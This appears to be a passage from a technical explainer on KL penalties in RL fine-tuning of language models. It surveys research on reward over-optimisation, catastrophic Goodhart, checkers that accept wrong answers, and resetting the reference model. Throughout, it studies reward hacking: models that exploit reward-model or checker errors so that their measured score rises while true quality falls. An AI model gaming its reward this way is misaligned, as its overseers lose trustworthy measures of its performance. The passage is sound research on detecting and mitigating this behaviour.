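Write the measured reward as $r = V + X$, where $V$ is the output's true value and $X$ is the error. The tilt then splits into two factors:

$$e^{r/\alpha} = e^{V/\alpha}\, e^{X/\alpha}.$$

A reward error of 0.1 in an output's favour raises its probability exactly as much as a true improvement of 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.01$, either one multiplies the output's odds by about 22,000.

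This need not be harmful. If $V$ and $X$ are independent under the pretrained model, each factor tilts its own variable, and the average true value rises as much as it would under a perfect reward with the same $\alpha$. The only loss is that tilting $X$ adds to the KL without raising the true value. With normal distributions of equal variance, this accounts for half the KL, so for a given KL the true gain is 71% of what a perfect reward would achieve. More generally, Kwa and colleagues prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as $\alpha$ falls to zero.

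In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. They called this *over-optimisation*. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the large model's score.

A more recent test had the same outcome. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a language-model judge, with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting. Since $p^*$ approaches the pretrained model as $\alpha$ grows, a large enough coefficient would have prevented the reward hacking, but also most of the improvement.

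The penalty did protect image quality in the Flow-GRPO experiments. The difference may be that those models could place objects correctly without producing ugly images. If good and bad outputs earn the same reward, $p^*$ keeps their relative probabilities from the pretrained model, so the good ones remain more likely. But a flaw that raises the reward makes flawed outputs more likely, relative to good ones, than they were under the pretrained model.

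Kwa and colleagues also attribute over-optimisation to dependence between the error and the true value, and show how little dependence it takes. Suppose $V$ follows a standard normal distribution. The measured reward is exact when $V$ is below −1 or above 1, but in between it has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The reward is then right on average at every level of quality. However, the highest scores come from mediocre outputs with lucky errors. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the average true value is about 0.9, whereas an exact reward would raise it to 10. (The paper gives the limit under extreme optimisation as 0. It is actually 1, but the conclusion stands.)

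### Heavy-tailed errors

If errors are heavy-tailed, the measured reward can grow without limit while the KL stays close to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL near zero keeps the average true value $V$ near the pretrained level, provided that $V$ is light-tailed. In the earlier example, the model produced outputs scoring above one million only once in 100,000 times, and the other 99,999 outputs were as good or bad as before.

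Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true value, but it shows only that such models exist. Whether training finds one depends on how the optimisation proceeds, and they think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow.

They are more worried about a fixed KL budget of the kind Ziegler and colleagues used. Suppose a model can adjust the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the exploited errors are. Once the expected reward is very large, making the exploits more extreme raises it the most, and the model loses little reward by comparison if it gives up ordinary quality to do so.

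A bounded reward rules this out, but clipping isn't always a good remedy. Profits and losses in stock trading are heavy-tailed, and a clipped reward could penalise a trading program no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. The danger seems remote for current language models, since scores from both reward models tested appeared mostly light-tailed. The practical problem is the dependence between errors and quality, which the KL penalty doesn't remove.

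### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Automatic checkers avoid the errors of a learned reward model but have their own. A program can pass all the available tests and still fail on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

A checker that accepts every correct answer and some errors gives both the same reward, so $p^*$ preserves the pretrained ratio between them. If the pretrained model gives 20% correct answers, 5% accepted errors and 75% rejected answers, the optimum for small $\alpha$ has about 80% correct answers and 20% accepted errors. Both become four times as common. With such a checker, the exact optimum is never less accurate than the pretrained model.

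Training can increase the share of errors among accepted answers. Moya and colleagues analyse gradient ascent on the checker's reward, without a penalty, in a model whose outputs share weights. The share may grow because an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones favours accepted errors even more. Accepted errors also contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they already are, which can reinforce their growth. In an experiment with a language model, the checker's reward rose while true accuracy fell.

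They also prove that the problem can't be detected from the training record. If someone swapped the labels "correct" and "accepted error", the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients would all stay the same. So no rule based on that record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers. Moya and colleagues recommend auditing a sample of accepted answers and using the results to correct the updates. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy.

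### Dropping the penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models nevertheless omit the KL penalty when a checker supplies the reward. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. It also replaces the reward model with a check of the final answer, which removes one reason for the penalty. Omitting the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run a frozen copy of the model.

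If $\alpha$ is already small, dropping the penalty gains almost no accuracy at the optimum. For example, if the pretrained model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the reward for success is 1, then $p^*$ solves it 69% of the time at $\alpha = 0.1$ and practically always at $\alpha = 0.001$. Dropping the penalty also removes the only term that distinguishes between mixes of correct answers, so the case for dropping it has to rest on what happens during training.

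The evidence for keeping the KL penalty is mixed. In *APO* (2025), models that take both images and text learned faster and did better on a visual reasoning benchmark when trained without the penalty. The model trained with it did consistently better on general benchmarks, which suggests that it forgot less. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, a suitably placed penalty also stabilised training on older samples. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to weaken or remove the penalty and reports that these can widen the range of solutions a model finds, but often destabilise training or encourage reward hacking.

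The KL penalty also doesn't fix an unsuitable reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty rather than for correct programs. The models' answers became shorter and less varied during training, and a KL coefficient of 0.005 delayed this collapse but didn't prevent it. The formula for $p^*$ doesn't apply here, because the reward changes with the model.

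### Resetting the anchor

A compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does this because the KL term can dominate the loss in long runs, until the model barely changes. It also argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models that haven't yet had supervised fine-tuning. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards short reasoning, uses a penalty with a moving reference to keep the model from learning to stop early before it has learned to reason briefly.

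If the reference is reset to the fine-tuned model after each round, $k$ rounds that each reach the optimum have the same effect as one round with a KL coefficient of $\alpha/k$. When the reward comes from a reward model, each round further amplifies that model's errors. Resetting is much less harmful with a pass/fail checker, because correct answers keep their pretrained odds relative to one another however many such rounds are run.

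*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) develops this into an argument for resets. A fixed penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much, and a weak penalty doesn't stop the model from losing correct answers. With resets, each round can use a stronger penalty and still contribute to a large total change. The paper proves that if each round comes close enough to its own optimum, the model keeps its range of correct answers and converges to the best possible reward. The condition matters because a reset discards the record of the model's earlier behaviour, so if one round loses a correct answer, the next round's penalty doesn't push the model to recover it.

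In experiments, resetting the reference has mostly helped. In *ARMOR* (2026), resetting it every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to higher peak performance than never resetting it. The quality of the reference also mattered. The method improved both a model at its peak and one whose performance had already dropped, but the model at its peak finished markedly higher.

The most informative comparison comes from human-feedback training, where accumulated tilting ought to be most dangerous. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference each round with keeping it fixed and lowering the coefficient to $\alpha/i$ in round $i$. The falling coefficient did better than a constant one, but resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that resets keep each round close to outputs on which the reward model was reliable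 in the round before. The two procedures would produce the same model each time if every round reached its optimum, so the difference must come from rounds that stopped short.
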